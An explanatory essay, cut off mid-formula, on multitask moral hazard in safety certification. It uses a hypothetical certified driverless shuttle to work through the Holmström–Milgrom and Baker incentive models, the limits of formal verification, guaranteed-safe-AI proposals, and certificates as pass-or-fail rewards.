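# Multitask moral hazard in safety certification: when certifying some risks draws effort away from others

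## Who acts, who pays and what a certificate covers

Multitask moral hazard is an incentive problem that arises when one party does several kinds of work for another, who can measure and reward only some of them. The first party then tends to shift effort toward the measured work. Economists developed the idea mainly for employment contracts, but it also applies to safety certificates. A certificate is a statement by a recognized body or a proof-checking program that a system meets a stated requirement. It is only a partial measure of safety, because a system can meet the requirement and still hurt people in many ways the requirement doesn't cover.

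Suppose a company makes a driverless airport shuttle and has a mathematical proof that the braking controller will stop the vehicle in time, provided the sensors report obstacles' positions correctly. A regulator accepts the proof and certifies the controller. No proof covers the sensors, the interface code that passes on their readings, the maintenance of the vehicle or the remote staff who supervise it. Does the company take less care of those things once it has its certificate, and if so, is the certificate the reason?

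Vehicles much like the hypothetical shuttle are already in service. Borrás (2026), in *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle*, reported that two fully automated electric buses run on the airport's grounds without a human monitor. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) similarly reports that the Norwegian road authority has allowed a bus from the Turkish maker Karsan to run without a safety driver in Stavanger, after a little over three years on the same route. Without a safety driver, there is one fewer person to catch a bad sensor reading.

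### Principals, agents and effort

Economists call the party that wants work done and sets the rewards the principal, and the party that does the work and chooses where its effort goes the agent. Moral hazard arises when the agent's choices affect a principal who cannot fully observe them. In the standard example, car insurance, a driver with full cover has less reason to be careful, so insurers leave part of the bill with the customer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the economics prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström shared, explains that the problem requires both that the parties' interests conflict and that the insurer cannot see everything the driver does. An insurer that saw every careless act could pay for true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness.

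"Effort" is a slightly misleading word here, and Holmström (2016) warned against reading it literally in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. For the shuttle, it includes engineers' hours, money for replacement sensors, the number of supervisors on a shift and a manager's attention. People who are working as hard as they can may still put too little effort into a particular task.

The shuttle involves several principals and agents, and some parties are both.

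- The regulator is a principal and the firm its agent. The regulator wants few injuries. It sees certificates and test reports, and much less of what happens in the depot.
- Inside the firm, management is the principal and the engineer the agent. Management can tell whether a proof is finished, because the checker accepts it or rejects it. Whether the engineer looked hard at an odd sensor reading is far more difficult to tell.
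- The company that operates the shuttle is the principal of its remote supervisors. It can log their hours and response times, but it cannot log how closely they were watching.
- A developer who trains an AI model, for example to recognize pedestrians, rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The developer is then the principal and the model the agent, though it is less obvious what "effort" means for a model than for a person.

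The regulator's incentives for a firm can affect the firm's incentives for its employees. If the regulator's approval is valuable to the firm, the firm may promote the engineers who obtain it, so the regulator's choice of what to certify indirectly influences how employees spend their time. But a firm that badly wants the certificate can still pay its maintenance crew to do maintenance, in which case the regulator's choice may not change the crew's work.

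### What the braking proof establishes

Some arithmetic makes the proof concrete. Suppose the shuttle travels at 6 meters per second (about 22 km/h), its controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, and its brakes slow it by at least 3 meters per second each second. Write v for the speed, T for the time between decisions and B for the braking rate. Once the brakes engage, the shuttle needs v²/2B = 6 meters to stop. If the controller decides against braking, the shuttle covers another vT = 0.6 meters before the next decision. A safe rule for a stationary obstacle is therefore to brake fully whenever the gap is shorter than

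vT + v²/2B = 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 meters.

The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. Here, the shuttle must always stop short of the obstacle. The world model is the mathematical description of the environment that the proof assumes. It contains the equations of motion, the obstacle, the figure for the brakes and the assumption that the reported gap equals the real one. The proof is a chain of logical steps from the world model and the controller's rule to the specification, and a computer program checks each step.

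If the sensors place the obstacle 2 meters too far away, the controller still follows its rule, but it brakes when the real gap is between 4 and 4.6 meters, and the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 3 meters per second. Worn brakes can also cause a collision. If B falls from 3 to 2, stopping takes 9 meters, but the rule leaves at most 6.6. In both cases the theorem remains true, but it no longer describes the vehicle.

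Researchers who verify real driving software divide the work in much the same way. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manufacturer that must show its regulator that a car with automatic emergency braking keeps a minimum distance in a stated percentage of cases, with a stated confidence. The paper splits the system into perception, control and brakes. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the control part meets its requirement, because that requirement does not depend on the environment. It can test braking performance separately. Perception is harder to guarantee. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy only if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser sensor's maker does so only if there is no rain or snow, and the camera, which relies on machine learning, has no guarantee.

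A safety proof for a controller can cover less than it seems to. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the part of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that steers and brakes along a planned path. The proof did not cover perception or planning, and it covered the controller's own code only indirectly. Describing the code faithfully required trigonometric functions that the proof software handled badly, so Ishii proved safety for a simplified model and then checked recordings of simulated drives to see whether the real program stayed within the model's limits. The vehicle reached its targets to within roughly 0.2–0.4 meters in position and 0.8 meters per second in speed. This is useful evidence, but only a finite number of simulated runs link the model to the code.

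Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, uses "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. Careful projects publish theirs. For example, seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a proof that extends down to its C code and, on some processors, to the binary. Its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof depends on the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly for one processor family and about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and on the hardware behaving as modeled. The developers also assume that the proof checker is correct, but they consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause trouble. *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, from Cryspen, a firm that sells verified cryptographic code, has a similar list that includes compilers and system libraries. Users may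 also expect behavior that nobody wrote into the specification, as the seL4 developers acknowledge. For example, a shuttle that stops short of every obstacle may still stop so sharply that a standing passenger falls.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to put AI systems in general on this footing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a critical system, and proposed that developers supply a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

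- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that others can audit that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The evidence may be a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

The phrase "relative to the world model" is an important qualification, and the paper gives a formula for its effect. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The shuttle makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed minimum for an hour's driving is about 96 percent. If poor sensor upkeep raises ε to one in 100,000, the minimum drops to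 about 70 percent, even though the proof and the certificate haven't changed.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this problem. Their definition requires a world model that includes every future effect relevant to the specification, and the shuttle's braking proof probably falls short of that standard because it assumes perfect sensors. For autonomous vehicles, they also want monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold and trigger a backup action if they don't. The worry about neglected parts therefore applies most directly to partial versions of the proposal, but those will probably come first. Dalrymple and colleagues foresee systems that combine rigorous models of the engineering with weaker models of people, which suggests that remote supervision would be among the last parts covered by a proof.

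Such proofs may also become much more common. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, is spending £59 million on a program that Dalrymple directs. The motive, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) announced that the program would stop investing in specialized AI systems and broaden its mathematical toolkit, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. The current plan, set out in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, is for fleets of AI agents to produce the verified products. If that works, proofs will become easier to produce first for whatever is easiest to state in mathematics.

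### The claim under test

A certificate's covered dimensions are the aspects of safety it applies to, and its uncovered dimensions are the rest. For the shuttle, they divide as follows.

| Part of the shuttle | Status | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rule | Covered | The controller brakes whenever the reported gap is too short |
| Sensors | Uncovered | The reported gap matches the real one |
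| Interface code | Uncovered | Readings and brake commands arrive intact and on time |
| Maintenance | Uncovered | The brakes still slow the shuttle at the assumed rate |
| Remote supervision | Uncovered | Somebody notices when events fall outside the model, and steps in |

The claim is that certification lowers effort on the uncovered parts below what it would otherwise have been. This is an example of effort shifting, in which a reward or requirement attached to one task reduces effort on another.

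Whether certification has drawn effort away from other risks depends on what the same firm would have done at the same time without the certificate. Suppose it would have spent 60 hours a week on the braking controller and 40 on everything else. If certification changes the figures to 80 and 40, the uncovered parts get a smaller share of the work but no fewer hours. If it changes them to 80 and 25, effort has shifted. A faulty sensor in a certified shuttle is weak evidence of a shift by itself, since the fault might have been there without the certificate. Care might also fall because the proof makes the shuttle seem safe to staff (risk compensation), even if nobody had rewarded them for producing it.

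There are good reasons to expect the opposite, that a proof will direct effort to the risks it leaves open. Vin and colleagues skipped tests of conditions that proofs and sensor guarantees had already settled, and ran more tests on the uncertain ones. With the same computing budget, they got a stronger result than by testing the whole system at once. The seL4 developers similarly argue that their list of assumptions leaves a few specific items to worry about instead of many thousands of lines of code. A proof of the braking rule could likewise let the shuttle's engineers go straight to the sensors. But both arguments concern what a proof allows a conscientious team to do. Even a better proof can't show what a firm will choose to do when the regulator rewards it for the proof and can barely see the sensors, because that depends on the firm's incentives.

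### Where the idea came from

Managers were complaining about this problem before economists modelled it. In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an updated version of a 1975 essay, Kerr (1995) observed that most organisms try to find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. The title has become a management proverb. Holmström thought the essay gave a fair warning but said rather little about what to do instead.

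Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the complaint its standard economic form. They began with a dispute of the time over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and concluded that a fixed wage would be better. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, how much teachers work and what they work on, and pay for measured results affects both. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents' conclusion can be correct even when the test measures basic skills well and teachers respond strongly to money. In the shuttle's case, the braking proof corresponds to the test score and sensor upkeep to creative thinking.

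Holmström later applied the same reasoning to safety. In his account of BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the company had pushed its exploration arm to be more aggressive. Successful exploration is easy to measure, unlike how strictly people follow safety rules. A short delay in servicing equipment or repairing a faulty part, particularly in a backup system, can seem to carry almost no risk, so people under pressure can easily accept it. Holmström called the push for exploration a likely cause among several, and one disaster explained in hindsight is weak evidence of how often effort shifts in this way. But it does suggest looking at repairs that the shuttle company could put off for another week.

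## The Holmström–Milgrom model of an agent with several tasks

Firms usually put off repairs because the people who could do them are busy with other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model centers on this competition between tasks. Rewarding one task leads the agent to do more of it, which can make every other task harder to attend to.

Let the shuttle company's management be the principal and one of its engineers the agent. The engineer has two tasks. Task 1 is the braking proof, which management measures by counting the requirements that the proof checker has accepted. Task 2 is looking after the sensors, which management cannot measure. The algebra is the same when the principal is a regulator and the agent is a firm, although some of the assumptions are then harder to defend.

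### The parts of the model

- **Efforts, t = (t1, …, tn).** The agent decides how much to put into each task, and the principal cannot see the decision.
- **Private cost, C(t).** This is what the effort costs the agent, expressed in money. It is convex, so each extra hour costs more than the last.
- **Benefit, B(t).** This goes to the principal, who may never observe it directly. Management may not learn for years how much good the sensor care did.
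- **Signals, x = μ(t) + ε.** The principal sees measures of performance. The function μ gives the average performance that the efforts produce, and ε is random error with a normal (bell-curve) distribution. The matrix Σ holds the variances of the errors, written σ1², σ2² and so on, and records whether errors in different measures tend to move together.
- **Pay, w = α1x1 + … + αnxn + β.** The salary is β, and each α is an incentive strength, the amount by which pay rises with each unit of measured performance.
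- **Risk aversion, r.** The larger r is, the more the agent dislikes uncertain pay.

The agent compares contracts by their certainty equivalent, the sure sum that would be exactly as good as the uncertain pay. With normal errors and an exponential utility function, it is

αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα.

This is average pay, minus the cost of effort, minus a risk premium. (The notation αᵀμ means α1μ1 + α2μ2 and so on.) With a single task the risk premium is ½rα²σ², so doubling the bonus rate quadruples the premium.

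The principal doesn't mind risk and receives B(t) minus average pay. Adding the two parties' positions together cancels the pay and leaves a joint surplus of

B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα.

The best contract maximizes this surplus, given that the agent will choose efforts in its own interest. The salary only divides the surplus between the principal and the agent, so "best" means best for the two of them together. Injuries to passengers matter only as far as they enter B or C. A conscientious regulator's B may include them in full, but a company's may include only the lawsuits and lost customers.

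### From effort to pay

Suppose each signal is simply effort plus error, so that μ(t) = t. The engineer does more of each task until the reward for a little more equals its extra cost:

αi = Ci for every task i.

Here Ci is the marginal cost of task i, the amount by which C rises with one more unit of ti. Cij is the change in the marginal cost of task i when the agent does one more unit of task j, and [Cij] is the matrix of these values. Differentiating the agent's condition shows that a small change in the rewards changes the efforts by [Cij]⁻¹ times that change.

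The principal chooses α with this response in mind. Each extra unit of effort adds its marginal benefit minus its marginal cost to the surplus, while stronger rewards increase the charge for risk. If B′ and C′ are the lists of marginal benefits and costs, the gain and the extra charge balance when

[Cij]⁻¹(B′ − C′) = rΣα.

The agent's condition makes C′ equal to α. Substituting it, multiplying both sides by [Cij] and collecting the terms in α gives the best contract:

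α = (I + r[Cij]Σ)⁻¹B′,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1.

When the tasks don't affect each other's costs and the measurement errors are independent, the formula splits into a separate one for each task, αi = Bi / (1 + rCiiσi²). If the measure is perfect or the agent doesn't mind risk, the principal should pay the task's full marginal value, Bi. The principal should pay less when the measure is noisier, the agent is more averse to risk, or Cii is larger. A large Cii means that the marginal cost climbs steeply, so the agent hardly responds to pay. Holmström singled out this responsiveness as the key to the model. A principal can change it, for example by changing what else the agent is free to do.

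### When management can't measure the second task

If management has no signal at all of sensor care, it can't pay for it, and α2 = 0. The engineer then looks after the sensors only up to the point where C2 = 0, where a little more care would begin to feel like a burden. The best reward for the braking proof becomes

α1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ1²(C11 − C12²/C22)].

The numerator is the value to management of one more unit of proof work, net of its side effect on sensor care. The extra unit changes the marginal cost of sensor care by C12. To bring that marginal cost back to zero, the engineer changes sensor care by −C12/C22 units, each worth B2 to management. If C12 is positive, the engineer cuts back on sensor care, and management should subtract the loss from what it is willing to pay for proofs.

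The denominator reduces the reward to allow for risk, as in the one-task case. The expression C11 − C12²/C22 is the rate at which the marginal cost of proof work rises when the engineer also adjusts sensor care. It is smaller than C11, so an engineer who can adjust sensor care responds more strongly to a bonus.

The sign of C12 therefore determines whether rewarding the proof harms the sensors. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes in cost, meaning that work on one raises the marginal cost of work on the other. If it is negative, they are complements, and work on one lowers that marginal cost. These definitions have spread well beyond employment contracts. For example, *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares them with how different qualities of an AI model's output can depend on each other.

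For the shuttle, either sign is plausible. If the same engineer does both jobs, ten hours on the proof make an eleventh hour, on the sensors, more tiring. But the proof may require the engineer to work out how large a sensor error the braking rule can tolerate. The engineer can then test the sensors more quickly, knowing what size of error to look for.

Good brakes and good sensors are complements in producing safety, since a braking rule is worth little if the sensors miss the obstacle. This cross-effect in the benefit affects how large B1 and B2 are, but it gives an engineer who works on one task no reason to work on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that the only cross-effects in the formula for pay are those in the agent's cost, C12. Two tasks can be complements for the passengers but substitutes for the engineer, and this is probably the most worrying case for a partial safety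 proof.

### The engineer's choices in numbers

A simple cost function makes the effect easy to calculate:

C = ½(t1² + t2²) + k·t1·t2 − t1 − t2.

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the engineer does. Since k is C12, the tasks are substitutes when k is positive and complements when it is negative. The last two terms represent the engineer's own motive to do the work, perhaps professional pride or not wanting anyone to get hurt. Because of this motive, the engineer enjoys the first units of effort and does some of both tasks even for a fixed salary.

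With a bonus of α per unit of proof work and nothing for sensor care, the engineer's two conditions are t1 + k·t2 = 1 + α and t2 + k·t1 = 1. Solving them gives

t1 = (1 + α − k) / (1 − k²) and t2 = (1 − k − kα) / (1 − k²).

The results for three bonus rates are as follows, with proof work first and sensor care second.

| Bonus rate α | Substitutes (k = 0.5) | Unrelated (k = 0) | Complements (k = −0.5) |
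|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 1.5 and 1 | 2.67 and 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 1 | 3.33 and 2.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, a larger bonus makes the engineer work more overall but less on the sensors. When the tasks are complements, the same bonus also improves the sensors. Proof work rises in all three columns, so a manager who sees only that the bonus produced more proofs can't tell what happened to the sensors. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, derives the same pattern for any convex cost function, provided the agent does some of both tasks. Under these conditions, effort on the rewarded task always rises, and effort on the unrewarded one falls when the tasks are substitutes.

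How large should the bonus be? Suppose that each unit of proof work is worth B1 to management, each unit of sensor care is worth B2, and the measure of proof work has no noise. The formula then reduces to

α1 = B1 − k·B2.

If k = 0.5 and both tasks are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5, half the value of the proof work. It raises the joint surplus from 2 to about 2.17, while a bonus of 1 would return it to 2. Even the best contract halves the care given to the sensors, from 0.67 to 0.33. A fall in unmeasured effort therefore doesn't prove that the principal has made a mistake, since the extra work on the brakes may be worth it.

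If sensor care is worth 2 per unit and proof work is still worth 1, the best bonus is zero. Management's benefit is 2 at all three bonus rates in the table, because each extra unit of proof work displaces half a unit of sensor care, which is worth twice as much per unit. A bonus would make the engineer work harder without increasing that benefit.

If sensor care is worth 3, the formula gives a reward of −0.5, which means charging the engineer for every requirement proved. This would not work, because the engineer could withhold finished proofs. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that zero is the best available reward when the agent can freely lower measured performance.

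With k = −0.5, the subtraction becomes an addition. If proof work is worth 1 and sensor care 2, the best bonus is 2, twice what the proof work is worth on its own. Management pays this much because proof work makes sensor care easier for the engineer, who then takes more care of the sensors.

### Why a perfect measure doesn't solve the problem

A proof checker measures proof work very accurately because luck plays very little part in the result, so σ1² in the formula is close to zero. The denominator is then close to 1, but the numerator doesn't change. The displacement of sensor care therefore does not depend on noise in the measure of proof work.

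A more accurate measure of proof work can even reduce care for the sensors. If k is still 0.5, both tasks' values are still 1, and the measure is noisy, with rσ1² = 1, the best bonus is about 0.29 and the engineer gives the sensors 0.48 units of care. Removing the noise raises the best bonus to 0.5, because management no longer has to compensate the engineer for risk, and sensor care drops to 0.33. The combined payoff to management and the engineer rises, even though the uncovered part of the shuttle gets less attention.

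A perfect measure of sensor care would help much more. Management could then pay the full value of both tasks, the engineer would do 1.33 units of each, and the surplus would be 2.67 instead of 2.17. This suggests that a regulator with a good proof of the braking rule would gain more from even a rough check on the sensors than from a second proof checker.

Holmström gave a simple argument for lowering the reward. Suppose an employer can count a salesperson's sales perfectly but can't easily judge their effect on the firm's reputation. If the employer pays the full value of each sale, the salesperson keeps selling until the last sale is worth only the effort it takes. A slight cut in the commission therefore loses almost no net value from sales, but it frees some time for building customers' long-term goodwill, of which the firm has too little. When the tasks are substitutes, a small first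 cut is always worthwhile. How much more to cut depends on how strongly the tasks compete and how badly the firm measures its reputation.

The principal can therefore encourage a task either by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. When nobody can measure sensor care, the principal can use pay to encourage it only by paying less for the competing tasks. The principal could also give the sensors to a different engineer.

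### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom used an extreme case to explain why homeowners who hire a builder to remodel a kitchen rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive. Buyers of commercial buildings often do offer such bonuses. The 1991 paper argues that commercial work is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check its quality. A homeowner can see when the builder finishes, but has much more trouble judging the builder's attention to detail or the quality of the builder's advice.

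Let t1 be the time a builder spends on punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and t2 the time spent on quality, which the homeowner can't. (Holmstrom and Milgrom number the two the other way round at this point.) The builder's cost, C(t1 + t2), depends only on total time. An extra hour adds the same amount to the cost whichever task it goes to, so the tasks are perfect substitutes for the builder. C is lowest at some total time t̄, so the builder will willingly work that long for a fixed wage. The homeowner's benefit, B(t1, t2), depends on both kinds of work, but quality is essential. If the builder spends no time on it, the job is worth nothing however punctual the builder is, so B(t1, 0) = 0.

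Proposition 1 states that the best linear contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus at all. The proof compares the three possibilities.

- **No bonus (α = 0).** The builder works for t̄ hours and doesn't mind how to divide them, so the homeowner can ask for the best division. This produces some positive benefit B*, and the surplus is B* − C(t̄).
- **A bonus for punctuality (α > 0).** An hour on punctuality now earns α, and an hour on quality costs just as much and earns nothing. The builder spends every hour on punctuality and the benefit is zero. The surplus is −C(t1) − ½rα²σ1². Since C is lowest at t̄, this is at most −C(t̄), which is less than B* − C(t̄).
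- **A penalty for punctuality (α < 0).** The builder spends all t̄ hours on quality. The homeowner could have had the same thing under a fixed wage just by asking for it, so the penalty gains nothing.

These comparisons hold even if the builder is indifferent to risk (r = 0) or the homeowner measures punctuality perfectly (σ1² = 0).

The engineer's cost function reaches this extreme at k = 1, where it becomes ½(t1 + t2)² − (t1 + t2). The cost is lowest when total effort is 1. Suppose the benefit is √(t1·t2), which is zero if either task gets no effort. With a fixed wage, management can ask for half a unit of effort on each task, and the surplus is 1. With a bonus of only 0.1, the engineer puts 1.1 units of effort into proof work and none into the sensors, and the surplus falls to about 0.5.

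I would be surprised to see such a sudden collapse in a real workshop. It occurs in the model only because an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other.

Real engineers who care about the sensors would probably not abandon them for a small bonus. The proposition is better read as a limiting case that workplaces approach as their tasks compete more directly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that the remodeling contracts also have another possible explanation. Homeowners often change their minds about the design during the work, and each change would cancel the agreed finishing date. Their other evidence came from the electronics industry, where manufacturers sell partly through their own employees and partly through independent agents on commission. Anderson and Schmittlein had found that difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted that a firm would use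 employees. This fits a version of the model in which salespeople must also build goodwill that nobody can measure.

Broader evidence on pay gives the model some indirect support. If risk were the main reason for weak bonuses, bonuses should be weaker in jobs where performance is noisier. Acemoglu notes that research by Prendergast found little sign of this across occupations, and that many professions hardly use performance pay at all. Competition between tasks could explain both facts, but so could workers' concern for their future careers, which can motivate them without a bonus. We therefore can't tell from the absence of bonuses which explanation is right.

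### Measures that diverge from true value

In the engineer's case, the count of accepted requirements measures one valuable task well, but another task has no measure. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analyzed a related problem in which the measure itself differs from what the principal wants. Baker showed that contracts based on such a measure generally fail to give ideal incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk.

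Suppose the engineer can prove important requirements, e1, or trivial ones, e2. Management values only the important ones, so B = e1, but the checker accepts both, so the count of proved requirements is x = e1 + e2. If the cost is ½(e1² + e2²), a bonus of α per proved requirement leads the engineer to choose e1 = e2 = α. The surplus is α − α², which is largest at α = ½, where it equals ¼. If management could pay for important requirements alone, the surplus would be ½, so paying on the count loses half of the possible gain even though the count contains no random error.

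The same calculation works for any weights. Let the principal's benefit be p1e1 + p2e2 and the measure g1e1 + g2e2. The best bonus is (p1g1 + p2g2) / (g1² + g2²), and it achieves a share of the possible surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors (p1, p2) and (g1, g2). It therefore achieves all of the possible surplus when the vectors point the same way, and the best bonus is zero when they are at right angles.

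Holmström and Milgrom's general model can represent both problems, and Holmström thought the choice between them should depend on the setting. Both seem relevant to a safety certificate. The braking proof does not cover the sensors, which is the 1991 problem. If the specification omits something important about braking itself, such as the comfort of standing passengers, even the measured task has Baker's problem.

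### The assumptions behind the result

The engineer's motive to work without a bonus matters much more here than it would with one task. Economists usually assume that an agent does nothing unless paid for it, which is a harmless simplification in one-task models. But Acemoglu shows that if the engineer dislikes sensor care from the first minute and management can't pay for it, the engineer does none, so a bonus for proofs can't reduce it. Effort can shift away from sensors only if the firm already has some reason to look after them, perhaps legal liability or the fear of a publicized crash.

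The strength of that motive also affects how much a shift in effort matters. If the shuttle company bore the full cost of every sensor failure, its cost function would include the full value of sensor care. A reward for the braking proof might draw some effort away from the sensors, but only when the company judged the exchange worthwhile after counting all the harm. The regulator would have no remaining B2 to subtract, so it could reward the proof at its full value. The problem is greatest when a firm has enough reason to maintain its sensors somewhat, but much less reason than the public has.

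The most important question for firms is probably whether the tasks are substitutes. An individual engineer has a limited number of hours, so k is likely to be positive. If a company can hire another technician at the going wage, extra proof work may not raise the cost of sensor care. But money may be short, and senior managers can attend to only so many things. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that most of their results, including Proposition 1, treat all tasks as equally good substitutes and leave out complements. The 1991 model shows what follows from each value of k, but somebody has to find out which value describes a given firm.

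The smooth changes in the engineer's effort also depend on the simple cost function. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied an agent such as a manager with several projects, where the tasks could be substitutes or complements. They found that the best incentive schemes are generally fragile, so a small change in circumstances can make effort collapse. An arrangement that keeps the sensors in good order this year might therefore fail after a modest change in the firm's costs.

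Management may also know less than Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal, who can't see the agent's effort but does know the agent's cost function. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) considered an agent who privately knows which of two tasks is easier. They found that this private knowledge makes the shift of effort between tasks, which they call the "effort-substitution problem", much worse. With openly announced linear rewards, the principal can't get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even by letting each agent pick from a menu of contracts. Keeping the agent uncertain about which task will earn more can sometimes restore the balance, but this requires a measure of both tasks, and management has none for the sensors.

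The agent also chooses efforts only once. In reality, the engineer may finish the braking proof in March and spend the rest of the year on the sensors, in which case the neglect is temporary. Brake wear may also go unnoticed for two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Economists have studied longer-running versions less. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) analyzes an investor who can't see what an entrepreneur is working on and pays a bonus for eventual success. Its author knew of no earlier dynamic version of the 1991 problem, though others may exist.

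The assumption of linear pay has a justification. James Mirrlees had shown that when the agent chooses effort only once and errors are normally distributed, a principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome by threatening an enormous punishment for extremely bad and extremely rare results. Nobody writes contracts like that, and Holmström explained why they would work badly in practice. A salesperson with a monthly target can watch the running total and, once the target is safe or out of reach, has reason to save the next customer for the following month. A constant commission gives the same reason to make every sale. In a 1987 paper, Holmström and Milgrom had proved that a linear contract is best when the agent can adjust effort continuously, given exponential utility and effort costs that amount to money. They also showed that the agent then keeps effort constant, so a model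 with a single choice of effort gives the same answer. This reasoning applies fairly well to a bonus for each requirement proved but badly to a certificate, because a firm that has proved nine-tenths of what the regulator requires usually gets nothing.

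## A certificate as a reward

A certificate is an all-or-nothing reward, so a firm gains nothing extra by exceeding the required standard. It is also public. Whitmeyer (2026) observed in *Labels* that grades, credentials and ratings inform the people who read them but also give others a prize to compete for. A regulator who introduces a certificate to inform passengers about shuttles therefore also creates a reward for the companies that make the shuttles.

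*Optimal Quality Certification* (2020) shows that, under standard assumptions, simple rules such as pass or fail are optimal when a certificate has to encourage effort as well as inform buyers. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that pass-or-fail tests are also likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, although society would gain from a higher standard.

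### How a certificate pays

The most valuable reward may be market access, since a shuttle company without the certificate may not be allowed to carry passengers. Airports may also pay more for a certified vehicle. If a court treats the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, a crash may cost the company less. Buyers who can't inspect the shuttle may also think better of the whole vehicle because it has a certificate.

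Access and a higher price work roughly like a fixed prize, because the company gets them by passing, however well it looks after the sensors. Liability and buyers' beliefs can also change what the company gains from another hour of sensor work. If the certificate protects the company from lawsuits over any crash, even one caused by a bad sensor, it has less to lose from a bad sensor.

The regulator sets the standard but usually not the size of the reward for meeting it. In Camboni and Carnehl's *Inputs or Outputs* (2025), buyers pay certified firms whatever they expect the products to be worth. The paper distinguishes tests of outputs, such as ENERGY STAR's limits on an appliance's energy use, from tests of inputs, such as ISO 9001's requirements for a firm's quality procedures. A pure input test can fail when buyers expect little from certified products, because the certificate then earns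 firms little and they don't invest. A braking proof guarantees an output of the controller, but for passengers who want a safe ride it is closer to an input. Its value therefore depends on what buyers believe about the rest of the shuttle.

### A bar in place of a bonus

The cost function from the linear model also applies when the reward is a certificate. The agent is now the shuttle company, and the covered and uncovered tasks are substitutes in cost (k = 0.5). The company already has a motive to do the work, because it wants to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. Without a certificate, it puts 0.67 units of effort into each task.

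Suppose the regulator offers a certificate, worth P to the company, for covered effort of at least s. A company that has to stretch to reach the bar will stop exactly there, because more covered effort would cost more and earn nothing. It then chooses uncovered effort t2 so that the marginal cost is zero:

t2 + 0.5s = 1, so t2 = 1 − 0.5s.

Substituting both efforts into the cost function shows that certifying costs the company ⅜(s − ⅔)² more than carrying on as before, so the company certifies if P is at least that large.

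| Bar s | Uncovered effort | Cost of certifying |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

With the bar at 1.33, a prize of 0.1 has no effect because it is too small to make the company certify. A prize of 0.2 brings covered effort up to the bar and cuts sensor care to 0.33, and a prize of 20 does the same. By contrast, doubling the bonus rate from 0.5 to 1 reduced sensor care from 0.33 to zero. Once the prize is large enough to induce compliance, the height of the bar matters and the size of the prize doesn't. A certificate's enormous commercial value is therefore not, on its own, a reason to expect severe neglect. The amount of covered work it requires beyond what the company would have done anyway matters more.

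If the company already does more than the certificate requires, the certificate doesn't change its effort. With the bar at 0.5, it collects the prize and still puts 0.67 units into each task. If the tasks are complements (k = −0.5), the company would put 2 units into each without a certificate, and a demanding bar of 2.67 also raises sensor care to 2.33.

Some evidence for the importance of the bar comes from eBay, which replaced its "Powerseller" badge in 2009 with a stricter one for "Top Rated Sellers". The new badge came with a 20 percent discount on eBay's commission and a better position in search results. In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) divided existing sellers into four groups by whether they had a badge before and after the change. Service changed significantly only among sellers who lost their badge and regained it within three months. That is partly true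 by construction, since they had to improve to regain it. The lack of significant change among sellers who kept their badge is more informative, because they also received the larger reward.

The size of the prize matters again when luck affects the result. If the measured effort contains a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, a little more effort raises the company's expected reward at the rate

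P·φ((s − t1)/σ)/σ,

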